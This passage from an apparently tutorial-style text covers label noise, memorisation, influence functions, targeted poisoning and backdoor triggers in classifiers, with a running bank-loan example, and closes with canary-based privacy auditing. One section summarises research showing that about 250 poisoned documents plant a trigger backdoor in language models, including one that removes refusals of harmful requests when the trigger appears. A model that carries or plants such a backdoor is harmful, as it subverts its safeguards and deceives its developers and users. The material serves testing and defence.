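The first two of the four networks are convolutional, which means they look for the same small visual patterns all over an image. All four learned the random labels almost perfectly, but this taught them nothing about classifying new images, where guessing is right 10% of the time. Training took at most a few times longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network matched 95.2% of the random labels.

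Zhang and colleagues also replaced between 0 and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. Some random labels matched the originals, so replacing 50% left about 55% correct. The network fitted the whole training set at every level, and its test error rose steadily towards the 90% expected from guessing.

These results undermined a common explanation of why networks do well on new data, which was that a network's design, or the regularisation used in training, keeps it from learning anything too complicated. The same network, trained in the same way, fitted true and random labels equally well, so a limit that doesn't depend on the data can't explain why the network does well on new data after training on true labels. Regularisation helped but wasn't essential. Two common forms of it raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%.

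The experiments showed only that networks could learn real data by memorising it, not that they do. Zhang and colleagues left open why networks trained on true labels do so well. Kernel methods can also fit every training label, and one that did so on MNIST had a test error of only 1.2%.

### Why wrong labels usually come later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the training data) 100 times, each from a different random start. With real data, the network got many images right in almost every run and many others wrong in almost every run. With random data, the images differed much less in difficulty. This suggests that some real images fit patterns the network learns quickly, which storing images one by one would not explain.

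When between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 were given random labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest.

A small calculation shows why a network would learn the features that images share before the details of individual images. Suppose 20 of 100 similar cat images have wrong labels. With the loss that most networks use, each image pushes the score for "cat" up or down by the difference between its label (1 for cat, 0 for anything else) and the predicted probability. If the network gives every image an 80% probability of being a cat, the 80 correct labels push the score up by 0.2 each and the 20 wrong ones push it down by 0.8 each. Both totals are 16, so they cancel. The network already classifies all the images correctly, and their shared features can't reduce the loss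 any further. It can improve its fit only by using details that distinguish individual images, which takes longer. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes the same two stages in a mathematical model, which learns shared signal first and individual noise afterwards.

### Reading a learning curve in two parts

A tester who flipped the labels knows which ones are wrong and can track the correctly labelled and flipped examples separately. The figures below are invented and describe a network with ten classes and 20% of its training labels flipped at random.

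| Epoch | Correct examples: label predicted | Flipped examples: true class predicted | Flipped examples: wrong label predicted | Overall training accuracy | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 78% | 2% | 64% | 79% |
| 5 | 95% | 92% | 1% | 76% | 92% |
| 20 | 97% | 55% | 40% | 86% | 86% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 78% |

A perfect classifier would score only 80% on these training labels, because it would disagree with every flipped one. The network's training accuracy at epoch 5 therefore makes it look less fully trained than it is. A training accuracy above 80% means the network has fitted some wrong labels. Between epochs 5 and 100, training accuracy rises by 24 points, and about 20 of those points come from the flipped examples.

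Until the network starts to fit the flipped labels, it should predict the true classes of the flipped examples about as often as it does for test examples. At epoch 20 it does so for only 55% of the flipped examples, compared with 86% of the test set, which is a sign of memorisation.

The same flips harm performance far more by epoch 100 than at epoch 5, so a response curve for a network should state the stopping rule. As with other settings, the tester should follow the owner's usual practice. If the owner always trains for 100 epochs, the last row is the relevant one.

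*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports these measurements for multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks), averaged over ten seeds. At epoch 5, the networks gave the true class for 96.3% of the corrupted examples when 20% of labels were corrupted, and for 82.8% when 80% were. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, and by epoch 200 the networks had memorised at least 96% of the wrong labels.

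Memorisation doesn't always reduce test accuracy. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on sums that included wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. At first, the models gave the right answers even for sums they had only seen with wrong ones. Later they memorised the wrong answers but still answered new sums almost perfectly.

Models can also memorise noisy labels faster than clean ones, as in the arithmetic experiments of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026). Test accuracy in those experiments improved substantially only long after training accuracy had reached 100%, so stopping early would have made the models worse. Stopping early would also not help with errors that follow a pattern. If annotators label every 4 with a closed top as a 9, a network can learn that mistake as easily as a true rule, so the wrong-label column would rise early.

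### Many wrong labels for each right one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues reported results that seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues. Rolnick's team kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a convolutional network still classified 91% of MNIST test digits correctly. With ten random labels for each correct one, a larger network scored 85% on CIFAR-10. With five, the right class was among a network's top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet test images.

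The main difference is that Zhang and colleagues replaced correct labels, while Rolnick and colleagues added wrong ones. Replacing ten elevenths of the labels on 50,000 images leaves about 4,500 untouched. Adding ten random labels per image gives the same proportion of noise but keeps all 50,000 correct labels. Noisier training sets also needed more correct labels. On MNIST, reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels with ten random ones for each, and about 10,000 with 50 for each.

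Even with 100 random labels for every clean one, the right label was still the most common. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 10.9% of the labels for each class were right, while each wrong label made up 9.9%. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* gives a theoretical basis for this by proving that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training set grows, provided that symmetric flips stay below the rate at which labels carry no information (90% for ten classes).

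Rolnick and colleagues mostly reused the same images, each appearing once with its correct label and many times with random ones. No network can fit contradictory labels for one image, so this set-up might have prevented the memorisation that Zhang and colleagues saw. To check, they took 2,500 correctly labelled digits, added either repeated or new images as noise, and found essentially no difference between the two. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so this comparison was limited to 23 noisy labels per correct one. They also picked the best learning rate (the size of each training step) at every noise level, so their results are for well-tuned networks.

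The kind of error mattered too. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, skewing the errors towards particular wrong classes did little harm until one wrong class became nearly as common as the right one. Adding images of pure static with random labels did no harm, presumably because static looks nothing like the real images. Rolnick and colleagues did not test errors chosen by an adversary.

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies about regularisation and early stopping comes from different test conditions. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the memorisation of random labels with little loss of performance on real data. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Inception fitted random labels despite a penalty on large weights, while AlexNet with the same kind of penalty did not. Whether regularisation prevents memorisation or only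 delays or limits it therefore depends on the network and the strength of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from early stopping on CIFAR-10, but they tested it with true labels, which contained little noise to memorise.

### Label errors in pretrained models

Many classifiers now start from a pretrained model, a network already trained on a large general dataset. Fine-tuning continues its training on a smaller set of labelled examples. Because the model already has useful features, it could learn a new task before it memorises many errors, but it also has ample capacity to memorise them.

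Label noise can do much more harm when training changes the whole network than when it changes only the final classifier. *LiLAW* (2025) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained image model to a task based on CIFAR-100. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while linear probing trains only a linear classifier on the fixed pretrained features. With 50% label noise, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 46.3% with full fine-tuning and from 81.0% to 74.7% with linear probing. Results also varied much more between random seeds with full fine-tuning.

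Limiting which weights can change during training doesn't always help when labels are wrong. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained the language model GPT-2 to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. With 40% of labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 75.5% when all its weights could change and 73.9% when only a small set of added weights could. The paper also tested two other models, which are small and old by current standards.

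| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

All three models did worst with 40% of labels flipped, which is close to the 50% limit for two classes. But Llama-2 scored higher with 30% flipped than with none, probably by chance, so gaps of a few points in this table mean little. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since Qwen2 is larger than GPT-2 and lost more accuracy. Typing errors in up to 40% of the training reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point.

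Khan and Misri trained their language-model classifier, Laya, and a logistic regression that used counts of words and short strings of letters on the same faulty labels. When 20% of the labels were randomly flipped, Laya lost 3.4 points and the logistic regression lost 6.9. At 40%, the losses were 8.7 and 19.5 points. Laya was trained for only four epochs, which may have limited memorisation. Its advantage was smaller when the wrong labels were plausible. With 20% of these, Laya lost 7.4 points and the logistic regression lost 10.1.

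The older findings therefore hold in part. Pretrained models can tolerate a moderate share of random errors, especially when training is short or changes few weights. They are more vulnerable to plausible errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work in which BERT, a pretrained language model, handled artificial random errors well but did much worse with realistic errors that depended on the text. This matches what Islam and colleagues found when they mislabelled difficult cases.

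### Fraction or count

Most of the studies so far give the corruption rate as a fraction of the training set. The same fraction of random errors can have different effects on training sets of different sizes. When Khan and Misri flipped 20% of the labels, Laya lost 5.6 points with 1,413 training rows and 3.4 points with 2,818, although the larger set contained about twice as many wrong labels. Each figure comes from one run, and the smaller set's loss is 4.6 points when measured against their other clean run of that size.

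Their results also separate the harm done by wrong labels from the harm done by losing correct ones. Laya scored 83.5% when trained on the larger set, which kept 2,270 correct labels after the flips. It scored 87.0% when trained on 2,108 correct rows and no wrong ones. At this size, losing some correct rows did little harm, and the wrong labels themselves lowered the score.

For planted triggers, the number of altered examples can matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

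Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which saw more than 20 times as much clean text. The attack should have been much weaker on the largest model if its success depended on the fraction of poisoned text.

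Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment closer to classification. They fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists this preserved performance among the standard measures of such attacks. Ordinary test accuracy may therefore not reveal the attack, as with the attack on Drebin.

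Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects in this experimental set-up, so the figure of 250 is not a safety threshold for classifiers. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more examples, and whether the backdoors would survive developers' usual further training. In one of their tests, continued training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

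The finding also depends on the trigger being rare in clean data. If the bank's file grew from 10,000 loans to 100,000, few of the new ones would be for exactly $13,370, so they would barely weaken the link the intruder planted with 50 invented loans. But the intruder's other method, relabelling 36 of the 48 defaults among 120 similar loans, would stop working. With ten times as many similar loans, 480 of 1,200 would be defaults, and relabelling 36 would lower the recorded default rate only from 40% to 37%, far above the bank's 15% cutoff. A tester at the bank should therefore report how many unchanged examples resemble the changed ones, as well as the number and fraction of examples changed.

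## Measuring the effect of single examples and planted patterns

A refused applicant would ask the bank which past loans led to the refusal, a narrower question than the bank's tester has asked so far. The direct way to find out is to take one loan out of the training file, retrain the classifier on the other 9,999 and see how its estimate for the applicant changes. Statisticians call this leave-one-out retraining.

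To test every example in the file, the bank would have to retrain 10,000 times. That may be feasible for a small decision tree, but a developer who trains a language model on billions of examples would need a full training run for each one. The runs must also be free of random variation, which could easily hide the effect of one example. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compared pairs of language-model runs that were identical except for one row of one batch. With each of eight random seeds, the model that had seen an added passage once still predicted it better fifty steps later than the paired model that had not seen it.

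### Estimating the effect without retraining

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) avoids most of this retraining by using influence functions, an older tool from robust statistics. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one example counted slightly more during training.

Suppose a model has parameters θ, and L(z, θ) is its loss on an example z. Training minimises the average loss over n examples, R(θ), and reaches the minimum at θ̂. Adding a small extra term, εL(z, θ), gives z more weight and moves the minimum. At the new minimum the gradient is again zero:

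∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, and it measures how sharply the average loss curves around the minimum. By the chain rule, the loss on a test example then changes at the rate

dL(z_test, θ̂)/dε = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The last factor measures how strongly the training example pushes the parameters to change. The Hessian represents how much the other examples limit that change, and the first factor measures how much the resulting change matters for the test example. Each training example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing it corresponds to ε = −1/n.

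The derivation requires a loss that can be differentiated twice and a strictly convex objective, meaning one that is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The following one-parameter model meets both conditions. Suppose the bank has 100 similar loans, of which 20 defaulted, and the model gives them all the same default probability p. Its parameter θ is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and training sets p to 0.2. With logistic loss, the gradient is p − 1 = −0.8 for a default and p = 0.2 for a repaid loan, and the Hessian is p(1 − p) = 0.16.

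Giving more weight to a default therefore raises θ at a rate of 0.8/0.16 = 5, and removing it should lower θ by 5/100 = 0.05. For a new customer who repays, the test gradient is 0.2, so the removal should lower the loss by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. When the model is refitted without the default, the loss falls by 0.01005. The table compares other estimates with the results of refitting.

| Change to the 100 loans | Estimated change in log-odds | Actual change |
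|---|---|---|
| Remove one default | −0.0500 | −0.0513 |
| Remove one repaid loan | +0.0125 | +0.0126 |
| Relabel one default as repaid | −0.0625 | −0.0637 |
| Relabel one repaid loan as a default | +0.0625 | +0.0614 |
| Remove 10 defaults | −0.50 | −0.69 |
| Remove all 20 defaults | −1.00 | No limit: p falls to 0 |

The estimates are good for single loans but poor for large groups, because the formula is a straight-line approximation from the starting point and the true effect curves away from that line.

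For larger models the Hessian is the main obstacle, since a million parameters would give it a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it. For each test example, they use an iterative method to solve for H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂), then multiply the result by the gradient of every training example. They checked the estimates on a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For a test image that the classifier got wrong, they retrained without each of the 500 most influential training images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

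A training example's influence on a prediction can also differ from its similarity to the test image. When Koh and Liang trained a classifier to separate 1s from 7s, some correctly labelled 7s made it less confident that a test image was a 7. Searching for the most similar training images would not show that these 7s were harmful.

### Removing an example and changing its label

In the table, removing a default has four times the effect of removing a repaid loan, but relabelling either one has the same effect. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) explain the difference in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*. For logistic loss and several other common losses, an example's influence equals the model's sensitivity to its label multiplied by its residual, which is the label minus the prediction. Here the sensitivity is 0.0625 for every loan. The residual is 0.8 for a default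 and −0.2 for a repaid loan, so their influences are 0.05 and −0.0125. These match the effects of removal in the table, with the signs reversed.

Ranking loans by influence to find the most damaging labels to flip would therefore put every default ahead of every repaid loan for no good reason. The error is worse in a network that has memorised its training labels. Its residuals are close to zero, so influence wrongly predicts almost no effect from changing a label. Geertsema and Geertsema mention a 2023 study that used influence to choose which labels to flip.

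They compared both measures' predictions with the changes found by refitting, using a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average change. On a ten-class digit classifier, label sensitivity scored 0.92 and influence scored −0.20. On three other datasets, label sensitivity scored at least 0.99 and influence again scored below zero. Calculating one prediction's sensitivity to a million labels took less than 0.2 seconds, after under five minutes of set-up. A tester who plans to flip labels should use label sensitivity, or the formula that Koh and Liang give for a changed example, which subtracts the old example's influence from the new one's.

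### Where the estimates fail

Influence functions don't apply to an ordinary decision tree, because the results of its tests change in jumps and have no gradient. Influence functions also need a second derivative, which the hinge loss of a support vector machine doesn't have at its corner.

Deep networks are smooth enough in many cases, but their objectives are not convex. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the estimates matched leave-one-out retraining well for logistic regression and poorly for neural networks. They traced most of the gap to three causes:

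- Real retraining starts from fresh random weights and may end at a different minimum, while the formula describes a small move from the current one.
- To make the Hessian invertible, programmers usually add a "damping" term, which has the effect of holding the new weights close to the old ones.
- Developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Retraining without an example then also shows the effect of further training.

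The straight-line approximation and errors in the numerical solution mattered much less, usually by a factor of ten or more. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate how the model would change if someone removed the example but kept the other predictions close to what they are now. That estimate can be enough for finding mislabelled examples, but it is a poor guide to what the bank would get by retraining a network from scratch.

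*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) argues that "influence" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the data is changed and how the model is retrained. Two methods that specify these differently can rank the same examples differently without either being wrong.

The effect of removing a group of examples is hard to estimate, even in convex models. The standard estimate adds up the estimates for the group's members, but *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that the effects of real retraining don't add up this way. If two past loans are almost identical, removing one may change little because the other remains, while removing both could change a decision.

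A training-data probe can test influence scores directly. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) separated all the training sentences with a particular grammatical feature, such as the one that makes "there are few cars" correct and "there are all cars" wrong. They trained one small language model with those sentences and another without them to find the test cases that depended on them. Then they checked whether three influence methods picked out the same sentences. On average, the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the feature, and the results varied with the feature, the model and the method. High scores can therefore help identify sentences to examine, but confirming their influence still requires removing them and retraining the model.

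### Following the whole training run

A newer method, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), does not assume that training ends at a minimum. It fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the final model depends only on how much weight each training example has. It then works backwards through the training steps to calculate how the final loss on a test example responds to each of these weights. This gives an exact influence function for that run.

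*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that a single pass like this can estimate the effect of removing any set of training examples, but only on one test example. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that the pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it took about 15 minutes on one processor. The two earlier methods they compared it with took 20 to 100 times as long for one test example, but their running time hardly increases with more test examples.

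To check the predictions, they removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for the earlier methods. When they fine-tuned a language model with two billion weights, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because this method also extrapolates linearly from the original training set.

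The method also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, and many standard procedures do not. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and analysing only what follows, which leaves out the influence of the earliest data. The method can also fail on long runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied it to the full training of a language model with 86 million weights. The numbers overflowed, and after a correction the predictions correlated with real retraining at only 0.17 to 0.22. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99.

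The method describes one run, so it suits questions about the model that refused a particular applicant. To learn how the algorithm usually behaves, the tester would have to average results over several seeds.

### How few labels could reverse a decision

Influence functions estimate the effect of each training example. The tool in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* instead starts from the decision. It searches among the linear classifiers that approve the applicant for the one that disagrees with the fewest original labels, since those labels would have to change for the applicant to be approved.

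Finding the exact number is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. For a small dataset, a program can solve it as an optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable per example that records whether the label changes. For larger datasets, the tool calculates two limits.

The tool finds the lower limit by dividing the training data into parts and calculating exactly the fewest errors that a classifier approving the applicant can make in each part. The true answer can't be below the sum of these minimums. To find the upper limit, the tool adds many copies of the applicant, labelled "approve", to the training set and trains an ordinary linear classifier. If that classifier approves the applicant, the number of original examples it gets wrong is an upper limit. The tool trains ten such classifiers and keeps the lowest number.

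On 15 datasets, the average upper limit ranged from about 1% of the training labels, for handwritten digits, to about 31%, for a set of loans. The lower limits were often uninformative, averaging less than one label on 11 of the datasets. For Census Income, which has 80,136 training examples, the lower limit averaged 87 labels and the upper limit 2,542, a wide range for the true answer.

The count also includes errors that were there from the start. Suppose the best linear classifier for 100 loans refuses the applicant and gets 12 loans wrong, while the best one that approves the applicant gets 15 wrong. The definition gives 15, although the two classifiers are only three errors apart. Such errors probably account for much of the largest totals. For film reviews represented by word counts, the average upper limit was 1,758 labels out of 6,920, while another method, based on influence functions,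 found sets averaging 67. When the experimenters flipped the labels in these smaller sets and retrained, 61% of the test reviews got the desired label, compared with 99% for the larger sets.

The upper limit shows only that a suitable linear classifier exists. The owner's own algorithm may produce a different one, and its answer may not change. Retraining after the tool's suggested flips gave the desired answer more than 90% of the time on eight datasets, but only 33% of the time on Census Income and 17% on the digits.

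Using the tool to contest a decision, as proposed, is still sensible when the list of label changes is short. Suppose the tool finds that changing seven past loans from "defaulted" to "repaid" would let a linear classifier approve the applicant. The bank can check those seven records. If two of the borrowers actually repaid, the applicant has specific grounds for asking the bank to correct the file and retrain the classifier. If all seven records are right, the short list shows only that the decision was close. Changing a different set of seven might also reverse the decision, so checking one list doesn't rule out errors elsewhere in the file.

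### Planted triggers as a test of shortcuts

Label changes test how a classifier copes with contradictory evidence. By adding a trigger, a tester can instead learn how readily it picks up a shortcut, a simple pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the real task. (A canary, a known example planted to see whether the model has stored it, belongs with auditing.)

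Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, bring the trigger in gradually. They train a classifier to minimise

loss on clean examples + β × loss on trigger examples + λ × penalty on large weights,

and raise β from 0, where the trigger examples have no effect, to 1, where they count as much as any others. At each value they measure the loss on test examples that contain the trigger, treating the attacker's chosen class as the right answer. Plotted against β, this loss gives the backdoor learning curve. If it drops early, the classifier learns the trigger easily.

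They summarise the start of the curve with the backdoor learning slope,

slope = −(2/π) arctan(dL/dβ), measured at β = 0.

The arctangent keeps the result between −1 and 1. A slope near 0 means the loss barely changes, and a slope near 1 means it falls very fast. The derivative in the formula is the sum of Koh and Liang's influence values over all pairs of a trigger example from the training set and a trigger example from the test set. Influence values, which can trace a decision to one loan, can therefore also measure how strongly a whole set of planted examples would affect a clean model.

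The experiments covered linear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (linear classifiers trained with squared error), and support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel. Each learned to tell two classes apart from 1,500 training images and was tested on another 500. Three pairs of classes came from each of three collections: MNIST digits such as 7 and 1, CIFAR-10 photographs such as airplanes and frogs, and Imagenette photographs such as tench (a fish) and trucks. For the photographs, the classifiers used features from a pretrained network.

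The trigger was a small patch in the lower right corner for the first two collections and a pattern spread over the whole image for Imagenette. It usually appeared in 10% of the training data. Each original class had its own trigger, because a linear classifier can't learn that one pattern turns 7s into 1s and 1s into 7s.

Curves fell faster with weaker regularisation (a smaller λ), with more trigger examples, and with larger or more visible triggers. The loss on clean test images stayed almost constant for classifiers flexible enough to learn both tasks. Regularisation and patch size matter because the regulariser penalises the sum of squared weights, and a larger patch can produce the same change in score with a smaller sum. For example, a patch of nine white pixels can raise a linear classifier's score from −1 to +1 with a weight of 2/9 on each pixel, which adds 9 × (2/9)² = 0.44 to the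 sum. A patch of 36 pixels adds only 0.11.

The most useful finding by Cinà and colleagues is that some settings give high accuracy on clean data while the trigger rarely works. Classifiers with these settings are strongly regularised, and those with a Gaussian kernel also have a smooth boundary. They are flexible enough to learn the real task, but not the trigger as well. Cinà and colleagues write at one point that weakly regularised linear classifiers have this property, but this is probably a slip, since their other results and their conclusion show the opposite. They advise owners to regularise as much as they can while keeping acceptable accuracy. The range of suitable settings shrinks when the trigger is larger or more visible, so the advice protects best against faint patterns.

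The slope is much less informative for deep networks. The exact derivative is unstable for these networks, so Cinà and colleagues estimated it by raising β from 0 to a small value and measuring the change in loss. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 on all ten Imagenette classes. The table gives four of the eight results, with β raised to 0.01.

| Network | Epochs | Training images with trigger | Slope | Trigger success |
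|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 5% | 0.9955 | 42% |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 15% | 0.9955 | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 5% | 0.9992 | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 15% | 0.9992 | 95% |

The first two rows have the same slope, although the trigger worked twice as often in the second. For a network, the tester should measure how often the trigger works.

### One altered pixel

A shortcut can be as small as one pixel and need no false labels. In *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018) picked one pixel position at random and set its blue value to zero in every training image of one class, such as airplanes, leaving all the labels correct. They then made the same change to test images of another class, such as frogs, to see whether networks would mistake them for airplanes. The table shows how often six networks misclassified images of the second class after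 training on original or altered data.

| Network | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, altered | House numbers, original | House numbers, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 28.7% | 87.2% | 12.9% | 91.4% |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 83.7% | 5.5% | 97.0% |
| VGG-16 | 5.3% | 90.1% | 3.7% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 23.8% | 42.4% | 3.6% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-18 adapted to small images | 4.7% | 74.1% | 3.9% | 89.5% |
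| DenseNet-121 | 2.6% | 60.7% | 2.6% | 68.1% |

Every training image of an airplane had the altered pixel, so a network could learn to detect the pixel instead of the airplane and then fail on airplanes without it. Accuracy during training did not reveal this problem because the validation images of airplanes had the altered pixel too, but an unaltered test set would. Alberti and colleagues accept that a real attacker would want to avoid this side effect.

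The unadapted ResNet-18 was the least affected, perhaps because it takes much larger images and enlarging the images to fit blurred the pixel. Smoothing the images or saving them in a compressed format such as JPEG could remove the mark, and early trials suggested that larger images would need more than one altered pixel.

### A forest that tolerates wrong labels but follows a trigger

The random forest in Khan and Abusager's study lost hardly any accuracy when they flipped labels at random. They also tested the same three classifiers with a trigger by placing a white 3×3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and labelling those images as class 0. After training, they added the square to test images from the other nine classes and counted how many each classifier assigned to class 0. The table gives the results for handwritten digits with 20% of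 the training images changed.

| | Accuracy lost, labels flipped | Accuracy lost, trigger planted | Triggered images classified as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.05 points | 0.25 points | 98.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 4.95 points | 1.15 points | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 0.75 points | 0.50 points | 100% |

The forest followed the trigger in every case at all three rates. On the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, it followed the trigger in 99.2% of cases when 5% of the images were changed and in 100% when more were changed. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Khan and Abusager warn against assuming that the most accurate classifier is the most secure.

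Both results follow from how a forest votes. A randomly flipped label conflicts with the labels of similar images, so the majority of trees outvote it. The trigger images, by contrast, are all labelled 0. Even at the 5% rate, the training set contains 400 of them, and a test on a pixel in the white corner separates them almost perfectly. With the usual settings for a forest, each split considers 28 of the 784 pixels, which gives it about a 28% chance of including at least one from the white square. Over ten successive splits, the chance is about 96%. Nearly every tree can therefore learn the trigger, and voting can't correct a mistake that the trees share.

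The linear classifiers learned the trigger almost as well, despite the protection that Cinà and colleagues found. This is probably partly because Khan and Abusager rescaled every pixel to have the same spread before training the classifiers. If a corner pixel is black in all the clean images and white in 5% of the training set, rescaling makes the difference between black and white about 4.6 times as large. The classifier can then learn the trigger with much smaller weights, which add about a twentieth as much to the regularisation penalty. An owner who relies on regularisation for protection should therefore test it with the same rescaling that the live system uses.

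These results come from a single seed and a conspicuous trigger, and Khan and Abusager did not try fewer than 400 altered images. They also don't report how often the clean classifiers put triggered images in class 0. On the digits that rate is probably close to zero, but in Fashion-MNIST class 0 is T-shirts, which classifiers easily confuse with shirts. A tester who repeats the experiment should run the clean classifier on the triggered images and count only the increase over its rate as the effect of the trigger.

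## Auditing and reconnaissance with the same method

Khan and Abusager planted a white square in their training images to see whether classifiers would learn a shortcut. Planted examples can also show how much someone can learn from a model about individual records in its training data. An auditor can use that information to protect the people those records describe, but an attacker can use the same technique for reconnaissance, which means collecting information about a model to attack it later.

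### Planting canaries to test a privacy guarantee

Suppose the bank lets other lenders query its classifier. One of them might try to work out whether a certain person's loan is in the training file, and so whether that person has borrowed from the bank. Researchers call this a membership inference attack. It usually relies on the loss, because models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones.

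Differential privacy limits how well any such attack can work. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set O of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. A small ε means one record can hardly change the probability of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, such as 0.00001. The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It limits how much each example can contribute to the weight update in one training step, then adds random noise to the combined contributions.

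The noise lowers accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results on CIFAR-10 in which the best accuracy was 60% at an ε of about 1, and exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8. Since e⁸ is about 3,000, the guarantee at the larger ε is very weak. Owners who accept such a large ε hope that the real leakage is much smaller than the proved limit.

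An auditor can check by planting a canary (a known example) in the training data. A mislabelled image works well. A model that has never seen a certain frog labelled "truck" will have a high loss on that label, while a model that has memorised it will have a low one. The auditor trains many models with the canary and many without it, and applies a test that answers "present" whenever the loss is below some cutoff. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the test answers "present" for models trained with the canary, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often it does so for the others. Taking O to be the set of models for which the test answers "present", the definition becomes

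TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, so ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

If the test returns "present" for 30% of the models with the canary and 2% of those without it, and δ is close to zero, ε must be at least ln(0.30/0.02) ≈ 2.7. The "absent" results give a second lower bound, ln(0.98/0.70) ≈ 0.34, and the auditor uses the larger of the two.

The measured rates could be off by chance, so the auditor replaces the TPR with the lowest value consistent with the results and the FPR with the highest. With 500 models of each kind and 95% confidence, these values are 0.260 and 0.036, and the lower bound on ε falls to about 2.0. With 100 of each kind, it falls to 1.1. If the bank had claimed an ε of 1, either result would contradict the claim. The likely cause would be a mistake in the proof or the program.

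### What audits have found

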